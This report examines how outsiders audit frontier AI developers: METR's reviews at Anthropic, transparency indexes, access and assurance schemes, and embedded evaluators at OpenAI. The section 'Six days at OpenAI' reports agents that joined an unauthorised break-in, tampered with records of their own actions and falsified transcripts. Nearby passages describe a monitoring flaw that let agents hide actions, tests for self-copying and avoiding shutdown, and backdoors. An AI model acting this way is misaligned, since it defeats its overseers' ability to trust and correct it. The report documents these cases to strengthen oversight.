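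Interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down, if staff feel free to talk. METR wanted to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers to its questions, to compare the two accounts. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's. One interview is only slightly better than none. Even if interviewees were chosen at random, which volunteers are not, and one employee in five knew of a problem, there would be an 80 percent chance that a single interviewee did not know about it. With ten interviewees, the chance that none of them knew would fall to about 11 percent.

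### What auditors can get wrong with partial data

Auditors of systems that make decisions about people often ask for data on past cases. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) compares three forms in which they might receive it.

| What the auditor receives | A comparable real audit | What caused errors in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of right and wrong predictions for each group | The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a fraud detector for childcare benefits (2021) | Very strong privacy noise, or moderate noise in small samples |
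| Individual records, with the model's predictions or the ability to query it | The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending (2016) | Small samples, missing details, blanks concentrated in one group, artificial records |
| Individual records without predictions, plus the type of model and its settings | The nonprofit La Quadrature du Net rebuilt a French fraud detector for family benefits (2023) | The same problems, and less data for the audit because rebuilding the model uses some up |

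To measure the errors, the researchers trained two models. One predicted whether people on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend within three years, using data on 25,835 people. The other predicted whether low-income residents of New York State had public health insurance, using 221,702 records. For each model, the researchers set aside 30 percent of the data for a simulated audit, in which the auditor estimated how differently the model treated two racial groups. They then degraded the audit data in various ways and checked how much the estimates changed. Because both models had fairly small racial gaps, the researchers also created versions with large gaps by changing the race recorded for many people.

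The simplest form of access did surprisingly well. A company can protect the people in its data by adding random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy. A smaller value of the parameter ε means more noise. At ε = 0.5, the noise used in the study typically changes a count by about three people, which hardly matters when the groups number in the hundreds. At ε = 0.05, it typically changes a count by about 28, which made the estimates unreliable for a sample of 1,000 people but still usable for samples above 5,000.

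These counts can be enough for a serious finding. The Dutch institute had no other data from the model, and its analysis later served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination. But an auditor who has only totals can't investigate what caused a gap or check that the company counted correctly. Zaccour and colleagues recommend publishing such counts routinely, in addition to giving auditors individual records.

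Individual records let auditors examine a system much more closely, but more can go wrong with them. In simulations where the parole model disadvantaged Black people by 7 percentage points, more than 10 percent of samples of 1,000 people would have led an auditor to conclude that it disadvantaged white people, as would 25 percent of samples of 500. Sampling error alone should produce this mistake less often, perhaps once in a hundred samples of 1,000. The simulations also retrained the model and resampled the data, which adds variation, so the risk in a single audit may be lower than these figures suggest.

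Missing columns are more dangerous because the auditor may not know about them. A company might remove several columns from its records to protect privacy, and the auditor might then run the incomplete records through the model. Estimates became unreliable after researchers removed just two or three of the least important columns in the health insurance case, and five to seven in the parole case. Where the true gap was large, missing columns made it look smaller. The company can prevent this problem by including the model's original predictions. Otherwise, the auditor needs a list of the model's inputs, which is one reason to ask for design documents even in a purely statistical audit.

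Missing values are easier to spot, but even a few can distort an audit. The researchers deleted 1 percent of the values for the five most important details, only for the disadvantaged group. Even when the auditors could obtain predictions, 28 percent of their estimates fell outside the range from the complete data. The share rose to about 75 percent when they had to rebuild the model, probably in part because this left less data for the audit itself.

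Synthetic data gave the worst results. Some companies offer these artificial records, which software generates to resemble the real ones statistically without describing real people. One widely used generator, PrivBayes, produced data in which treatment looked equal whether the true gap was small or large. Others preserved some of the gap, but every generator tested understated it, and hardly any of the estimates fell within the correct range. Newer generators may do better, but until someone demonstrates this for the kind of system being audited, an auditor shouldn't accept a finding of equal treatment based on synthetic data.

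Real audits could easily be harder than these simulations, which introduced one problem at a time and assumed that the auditor knew everyone's race and the true outcome. In criminal justice, the recorded outcome may be biased. People who live where police make more arrests are more likely to be recorded as reoffenders, even if they commit no more crimes than others.

### What companies publish

Anyone can read what a company publishes about its models without needing an agreement with the company. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much developers disclose about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which others can build applications. It checks for 100 kinds of disclosure and gives a developer one point for each it makes. Of these, 34 concern how the company made the model, including its data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model and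 its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Several would directly help an external auditor, such as a log of changes, the system prompt, reports of misuse, and a statement of whether the company serves customers a compressed version of the model.

The third edition appeared in December 2025, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described it as the current one in October 2026. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any year, while xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They published many test results, but often too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests.

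The fall in the average score from 58 to about 41 exaggerates how much less companies disclose. Wan and colleagues changed the criteria and made several of them stricter. They also added four companies, all of which scored poorly; the other nine averaged about 49. The 2024 average also included companies that the new edition left out. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, reports that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report about themselves, down from 74 percent the year before. The researchers collected the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, and may have missed some of it.

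Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

A company could get a perfect score on the index with false information, because the researchers award points for sufficiently specific statements without inspecting the model or the company's records. For example, a hosting company that says it never compresses its models would count as transparent about compression even if an auditor could find compressed weights on its servers. Verifying the statement requires an independent measurement or access to the records behind it. Public disclosures still help auditors by giving them specific claims to check and making it harder for the company to change its story later.

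### Auditing a written argument

Some developers now publish long arguments that their models are safe enough. Without testing the model, an auditor can examine whether the evidence in such an argument is what the company says it is and whether the conclusion follows from it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines one section of a report that Anthropic published in February 2026. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software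 around it.

METR received the survey questions, summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic also sent examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes. METR drew on material from its previous review as well, including the answers to more than two dozen questions and passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report.

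The survey questions showed that employees could choose no probability lower than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each saw a 40 percent chance would have given the same answer as sixteen who saw almost none, so the survey couldn't show that the probability was very low. The wording may also have influenced the answers, since one heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work, because of its earlier experiments with software developers.

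Five of the 16 participants had initially chosen an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted these five and later reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Readers of the published report could not have discovered this. Following up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk could also have biased the result, although METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured them strongly.

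Anthropic's reasoning had two gaps that better survey results would not have fixed. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, but gave no explicit argument that dangerous automation would appear in AI research first. It also considered only full automation. METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enough to be dangerous if AI carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction.

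METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion anyway. In its May summary, METR (2026) said it would "likely disagree" if it had only Anthropic's original evidence. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 helped persuade it, as did months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a key field. This evidence was not available when Anthropic released the model. It would also be missing for a model that a company used only internally, where a sound written argument matters most.

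There was much that METR couldn't check. It saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and it lacked the expertise to investigate whether AI research is an early indicator for fields such as biology or cybersecurity. In the 2025 review, it could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into one model compared with another. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that the company had not trained the model to hide its abilities. A company that has to confirm such a list must at least commit itself on specific points.

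Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the 2026 review. It did not, and it removed nothing, but METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. METR published two versions of the review, one of the section as it stood and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. In the first, METR calls the miscounted answer a significant issue, and in the second it reports no problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR (2026) had also published two versions of its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. Both times it advised readers to use the review of the original, which shows what Anthropic had claimed before an outsider checked it.

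The review of the February report took about two months, and its conclusions did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model. Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of that report but had not done so.

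## Levels of access and levels of assurance

METR spent about two months reviewing Anthropic's February report, whereas SecureBio had four business days with the Astra model. Both count as external assessment, so readers need a way to distinguish between such assessments. Two groups of researchers published schemes for this in January 2026. Charnock and colleagues grade the access an evaluator receives, while Brundage and colleagues grade how far readers can trust an auditor's conclusion.

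### What an evaluator receives

Charnock and colleagues treat model access, information about the model and evaluation time separately, because a company may provide a lot of one and little of another. Model access ranges from none before release to full white-box access. Information can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For a company's internal tests, minimal information means the company's claims about the results, substantial information adds the methods and sample sizes, and comprehensive information includes full reports and transcripts. Time ranges from a few days to more than 20 business days. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

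These three aspects affect one another. An evaluator with one week has little use for thousands of pages of transcripts. Output probabilities can partly make up for a short visit, because they give precise estimates from fewer samples. But a backdoor (a planted flaw that a secret trigger activates) would be very hard to detect with queries alone, even if the evaluator could read all the training data.

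From these aspects, Charnock and colleagues build three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release, earlier checkpoints, a version without refusal training, the model's written reasoning, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks words, output probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, direct access to the filters |
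| Training data | Topics the developer included or excluded | Nothing | Detailed contents and how the developer selected them |
| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Detailed settings | Design of the software around the model |
| Internal tests | The company's statements about its results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list, their design and measured performance | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules for staff access |
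| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |
| Standard in the EU code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row refers to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers who sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. The code doesn't define this in detail, but it distinguishes accepted practice among developers, the forefront of research and technology, and techniques more advanced than that. Charnock and colleagues matched their levels to these three standards themselves, and they acknowledge that others may read the code differently. For example, they infer part of AL1 from a rule about monitoring after release, which gives evaluators the model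 versions with the fewest safeguards. They argue that tests before release need the same versions and carry similar security risks. They also note that a developer who follows best practice, or even the state of the art, doesn't necessarily comply with the code.

The researchers conclude from precedents that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, have given British and American government institutes several versions of their filters, with details of the design and known weaknesses. The researchers used public information, so some private arrangements may already provide more access than they assume.

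The short descriptions of the levels omit some exceptions. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as "minimal information", although it includes information about the design and performance of the filters, which they elsewhere class as substantial. They describe AL2 as grey-box access, but it doesn't include activations, so an evaluator at this level couldn't train a probe on them. They also write that AL1 leaves too little time to design new tests, yet they give it the same 20-day minimum as AL2. Some evaluations were shorter than that minimum. For example, the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

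### Four levels of assurance

An assurance level describes how confident an auditor is in a conclusion. It is not a safety rating, since an auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Scope and duration | Main evidence | Confidence claimed | What could still mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
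| AAL-1, limited | One system, for a few weeks to a few months | The auditor's own tests, some documents, the company's written statements | No glaring problems in what the auditor examined | Any deliberate concealment, or abilities that take skill to bring out |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices, for months | Grey-box access, repeats of some internal tests, decision records, interviews across departments | Several common sources of error ruled out | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
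| AAL-3, high | All company activities, for several years | White-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Conclusion highly likely to be true | Compromised monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | All company activities, continuously | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware | Conclusion holds even if a well-funded company tries to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen |

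At AAL-2, the auditor no longer relies mainly on the company's word, as it does at AAL-1. Suppose a developer states that it tested a model for dangerous abilities before deciding to release it. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts this, while an AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the tests, reads the record of the decision, and checks that customers are getting the model the developer tested. These checks should expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but they could miss a determined fraud.

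To reach AAL-3, the auditor also has to find out about models that the company never mentioned. One method is to account for the company's computing power. If a large share of its chips ran for a month and nobody can explain what they did, the company may have trained an undisclosed model. AAL-4 is for situations where the parties expect each other to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

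Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The most advanced might be companies that, in the past year, produced a system at most three months behind the best at the time. They very loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

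In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become achievable by the middle of the year if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors standardised their methods. They described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. They thought significant investment might make these possible in early and late 2027 respectively, but called both dates uncertain. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit from more demand for audits. The paper nevertheless acknowledges that an AAL-1 engagement would be too limited to count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

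### One audit on both scales

Suppose the developer of the pharmacy's language model lets an outside team test its next model for 20 business days before release. The team gets everything in AL2, including permission to fine-tune the model and a detailed description of the developer's own tests. It interviews two managers about who is responsible for safety. But it sees no records of release decisions and can't check which version customers will use.

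This audit has AL2 access but only AAL-1 assurance. The team can measure the received model's abilities fairly well, but it would probably not notice if the developer had supplied a weaker model or concealed a failed test.

The developer could raise the access to AL3 by adding activations, gradients, full test reports and another two weeks. The team would learn more about this model, but would still have to trust the developer about the version in use and about every other model the company runs. To reach AAL-2, the team would need decision records, interviews across several departments, a comparison of the tested model with the deployed one, and months instead of weeks. Grey-box access would be enough for all of this. Charnock and colleagues leave out interviews and decision records because their scheme covers testing a model for dangerous capabilities, not auditing a whole company.

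A team can also have deep access and use it badly. If it receives the weights but only runs a public exam that the model may have memorised, its conclusion is no more reliable than one from a team that ran the same exam through an API.

The numbers in the two schemes don't correspond either. For example, an AAL-1 auditor sees the raw scores from which the model calculates its output probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. An audit report that mentions only "level 1" is therefore ambiguous, and even a report that names the scheme should list what access the auditor received.

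### How a report can state its gaps

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard summary to accompany an evaluation. It covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The auditors also explain their choices, assumptions and limitations. Several questions on the accompanying checklist deal directly with incomplete evidence:

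- Which parts of the system did the audit exclude, and which did the company restrict?
- Did the auditors have enough time and computing power for every test they had planned?
- Did a contract, such as a confidentiality agreement, limit what they could do or publish?
- What information will the public version leave out?
- Which changes to the system or its use would make the findings obsolete?

Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports published between 2023 and early 2025 and found that few answered these questions. They gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points per topic. The average was 1.25 for describing what the evaluation covered, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for conflicts of interest and contracts. Just seven reports gave any information about access and resources, and none did so comprehensively. No report gave the conditions that would make its findings obsolete. The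 sample includes developers' reports on their own models, and reporting may have improved since early 2025. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report that explains why nobody reviewed it gets full marks for that topic.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give a reason for each topic they exclude, such as a lack of resources, irrelevance to the system, or a refusal by the company. Readers need the reason because a refusal should worry them more than an irrelevant topic. If the company publishes only a summary, Brundage and colleagues also want the auditor to attest that it is fair.

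A useful redaction statement explains what each removed passage was about, who asked for its removal and why, and whether the missing text would change the reader's view of the conclusion. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the company removed dangerous instructions or embarrassing criticism.

### What financial auditors do when evidence is missing

Financial auditors have standard wording for incomplete evidence. Under *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), published by Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, the wording depends on how much of the accounts the missing evidence could affect. If the possible errors are material but confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for the possible effects of" the gap. If the possible errors could be both material and pervasive, for example because they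 might affect a large proportion of the accounts, the auditor issues a disclaimer of opinion. The auditor then states that it doesn't express an opinion, and that the company engaged it to audit the accounts, rather than that it has audited them. In both cases, the auditor has to explain why the evidence was missing.

IAASA also sets out what to do if managers restrict an audit that has already begun, and the restriction is likely to lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer:

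1. The auditor asks the managers to remove the restriction.
2. If they refuse, the auditor informs the people who oversee them, such as the board, and looks for another way to get the evidence.
3. If there is none, and the possible errors are material but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion.
4. If the possible errors are material and pervasive, the auditor withdraws where this is practicable and legal, and otherwise issues a disclaimer.

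Brundage and colleagues cite the international version of this standard to support drawing adverse conclusions from unjustified refusals. The Irish edition, at least, is more cautious. An adverse opinion, which states that the accounts are wrong, requires sufficient evidence of material and pervasive errors. A refusal alone leads to a qualified opinion, a withdrawal or a disclaimer. This seems fairer for AI audits too, since a company with nothing to hide may still refuse access for legal or security reasons. But a disclaimer puts less pressure on an AI company. If the audit was voluntary, the company may be able to keep the report private, whereas a company legally required to publish audited accounts can't easily ignore a disclaimer.

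Financial auditors also judge accounts against an accounting framework. AI auditors have no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria, so they need to state exactly which claim they are judging before they can qualify their opinion of it. A financial auditor who issues a disclaimer on the accounts as a whole may not approve one part of them in the same report, because this would contradict the disclaimer. This rule is hard to transfer to AI audits, because nearly everything an AI auditor finds concerns only a part of the system. A more practical rule might be to state what the audit does not cover before giving any favourable result.

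### The same finding, worded twice

Suppose the team with AL2 access checked whether the model could explain how to make controlled drugs, and found no workable instructions. A conclusion that is much too strong would be:

> Our independent audit confirms that the model is safe and cannot help anyone make controlled drugs.

The evidence supports something closer to this:

> This audit covers one risk and one version of the model. We did not check that customers use the same version. From 2 to 27 March 2026, with the model's safety filters off, we sent it 600 different requests for instructions for making controlled drugs. We repeated the requests after training the model on 50 worked examples. Two chemists found no workable instructions in either set of replies. For requests like ours, this rules out a failure rate above about 0.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided the chemists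 recognised every failure. People with more time or skill might obtain workable instructions. The developer described its own chemistry tests but did not show us the transcripts, so we express no opinion on its claim that they found no danger. At the developer's request, we removed two example questions that could help people make drugs. Removing them does not affect our conclusion. The conclusion no longer applies if the developer changes the model or its tools.

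The second version is less convenient for a press release, but a buyer can use it to decide what to ask next. The pharmacy, for example, could ask the developer for the transcripts or have someone compare the audited model with the one it rents.

### Labels, independence and capacity

Companies can come to pursue an assurance level for its own sake. Brundage and colleagues relate this risk to Goodhart's law, which holds that people who have to meet a target tend to optimise for the target instead of the purpose behind it. A company could, for instance, get a respectable level for its best-behaved product while its staff use a riskier model internally. To prevent this, the researchers want standards with lasting goals but flexible methods, and certificates that lapse when the system changes. They also propose an independent body, modelled on the one that oversees US financial auditors, to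 oversee AI auditors. It could have a second team repeat an audit and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

Creating such a body may require new laws, and until then Brundage and colleagues would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers. That pressure may be weak, since many of them can't judge an audit's quality and will look mainly at the label. Charnock and colleagues intend their taxonomy to let companies and evaluators choose different levels for different aspects, and they expect to revise it as practices change. This flexibility is another reason for reports to list what the evaluators received and give the date of any level they claim.

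Deep access may also make auditors less independent. An auditor who works with a company for years may come to depend on its goodwill, even if access to internal evidence reduces the need to rely on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit and require waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They would also limit the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client. In other fields the limit is often 10 or 15 percent, but they admit this may be too strict for an industry with so few large companies. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

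These rules address financial dependence better than dependence on access. Even an evaluator like METR, which accepts no payment from AI companies, needs their goodwill to test unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues recognise that auditors may fear losing access after an unfavourable finding. Standard contracts could help, but a company that grants access voluntarily can still decline to renew it.

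Few organisations could carry out audits at the higher levels. An AAL-3 audit needs experts in AI, information security, company governance and specialised risks such as biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialist firms and take responsibility for the whole result, and that academics could train to do some of the work. They also favour carefully limited legal protection for auditors. Without it, a small firm could face a lawsuit far larger than its fee, and so might avoid the riskiest systems. Charnock and colleagues think that standard terms and a dedicated contact person would reduce the burden on AI companies' staff.

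None of this would produce enough auditors quickly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than the field can deliver would encourage auditors to cut corners. They recommend that the leading companies start AAL-3 pilots anyway, using existing methods such as intensive background checks on a small number of auditors. They expect these methods mostly won't scale to the whole industry, but the pilots would show which of the missing tools auditors need most.

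## Outside evaluators inside AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The team, which later became METR, had only early versions of the model and could not fine-tune them. It found these versions ineffective at the tasks. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card that the released version had improved in ways that might matter, and that a reliable judgement would require testing that version and training it further.

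By the summer of 2026, METR's staff were working in the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic and reading internal records. They could see far more than the 2023 team could, but they often had too little time to study all of it, and the companies kept some control over what METR could publish.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' working conditions as well as their findings.

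OpenAI chose the period the evaluators could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation's seven questions covered what the agents did, how they worked together, why they joined an attack they recognised as outside their task, and how they tried to tamper with records of their own actions. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. Readers can therefore learn a lot from the report about the agents' conduct, but little about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

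OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July. It invited them back on 5 August, because they had questions about how it had put the data together, and on 15 August, after they pointed out gaps in the data. The extra visits corrected at least one serious misunderstanding. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the agents' messages, and until the third visit the investigators thought it meant a phase of a joint project. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to the agent that had been directing hundreds of others. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the report might have included this error.

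By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have 144 hours, or less than seven minutes per transcript, even if they read nothing else. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

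Some of the transcripts were also false in places, because the agents under investigation had found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. The investigators found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, and may have missed others. The data also left out some of the agents' communication, and the investigators never found out why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. They did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before publication, so their work does not confirm its claims.

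OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

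METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to OpenAI that summer, from 21 July to 11 August, to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and the computers it issued to them never left the building.

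With this access, the two researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They could hardly have found it through a public API. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it redacted. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its deployed safeguards, but they had not checked. Their findings apply to the system as it was on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked.

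### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR spent between seven and eight times as many working days at Anthropic as the Hugging Face investigators spent at OpenAI. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. About two and a half full-time staff worked on the study and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic provided benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models, and data on computing power, headcount and its staff's use of AI.

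METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

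The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of method. When METR varied its method, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR wrote that it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

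Outsiders could not have made this estimate, because part of the evidence came from models that nobody outside the company could use. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump.

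METR was less certain about the cause. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply started to increase its training computation faster. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

The interviews and informal staff polls are weaker evidence. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. In its earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR had doubted that people can judge this accurately. Even if the employees were right, being 12 times as productive at particular tasks does not make a company's models improve 12 times as fast, because much research has to wait for experiments to finish. Fifteen interviews can also easily miss a problem that only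 a few employees know about.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but it wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

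The redactions affected some conclusions more than others. Readers can partly examine the benchmark trend, but not the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of computing power. METR wrote that it had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks. Mowshowitz is alarmed by this conclusion, but notes that Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. Readers who expect a particular bottleneck to slow the company down soon therefore can't tell whether METR considered it.

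This matters more because the hidden evidence was ambiguous, and other experts might have read it differently. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. METR's team also disagreed internally, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

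Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

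The argument about a roadmap is serious. If a technique doubled the speed of research, publishing it would probably help every other developer. But the argument only justifies keeping the evidence from people who could use it to build models or who might leak it. Anthropic could still let a second evaluator read the full version and report whether it agreed with METR. Both commercial and safety reasons favored withholding the evidence, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Anthropic was then about to go public, which gave it a strong interest in protecting its secrets.

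### The September pledges and the talks that followed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed his company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. He said the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

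Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, however, cites two people familiar with the private negotiations who said that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. The talks with Anthropic had apparently progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports, and said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

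Both accounts could be true. A company that can redact anything confidential does not need to approve the text, because it can remove the evidence for a conclusion without changing the conclusion itself. Reuters also saw an existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The effect of such a clause depends mostly on how broadly the contract defines "confidential".

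The companies also worried that evaluators might leak confidential information they remembered. Measures under discussion included having company staff watch embedded teams as they worked, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would make leaks less likely, but it would also reduce the number of assessments because the field has few qualified people. It could also make it harder for evaluators to compare companies and notice when one company's practices were unusually weak.

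METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it wanted evaluators to have, ideally, the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Under its policy, METR must be able to disclose whether a company has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the redacted material.

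### Anthropic's three tiers

A day later, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing.

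| Tier | Evaluator named in October 2026 | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
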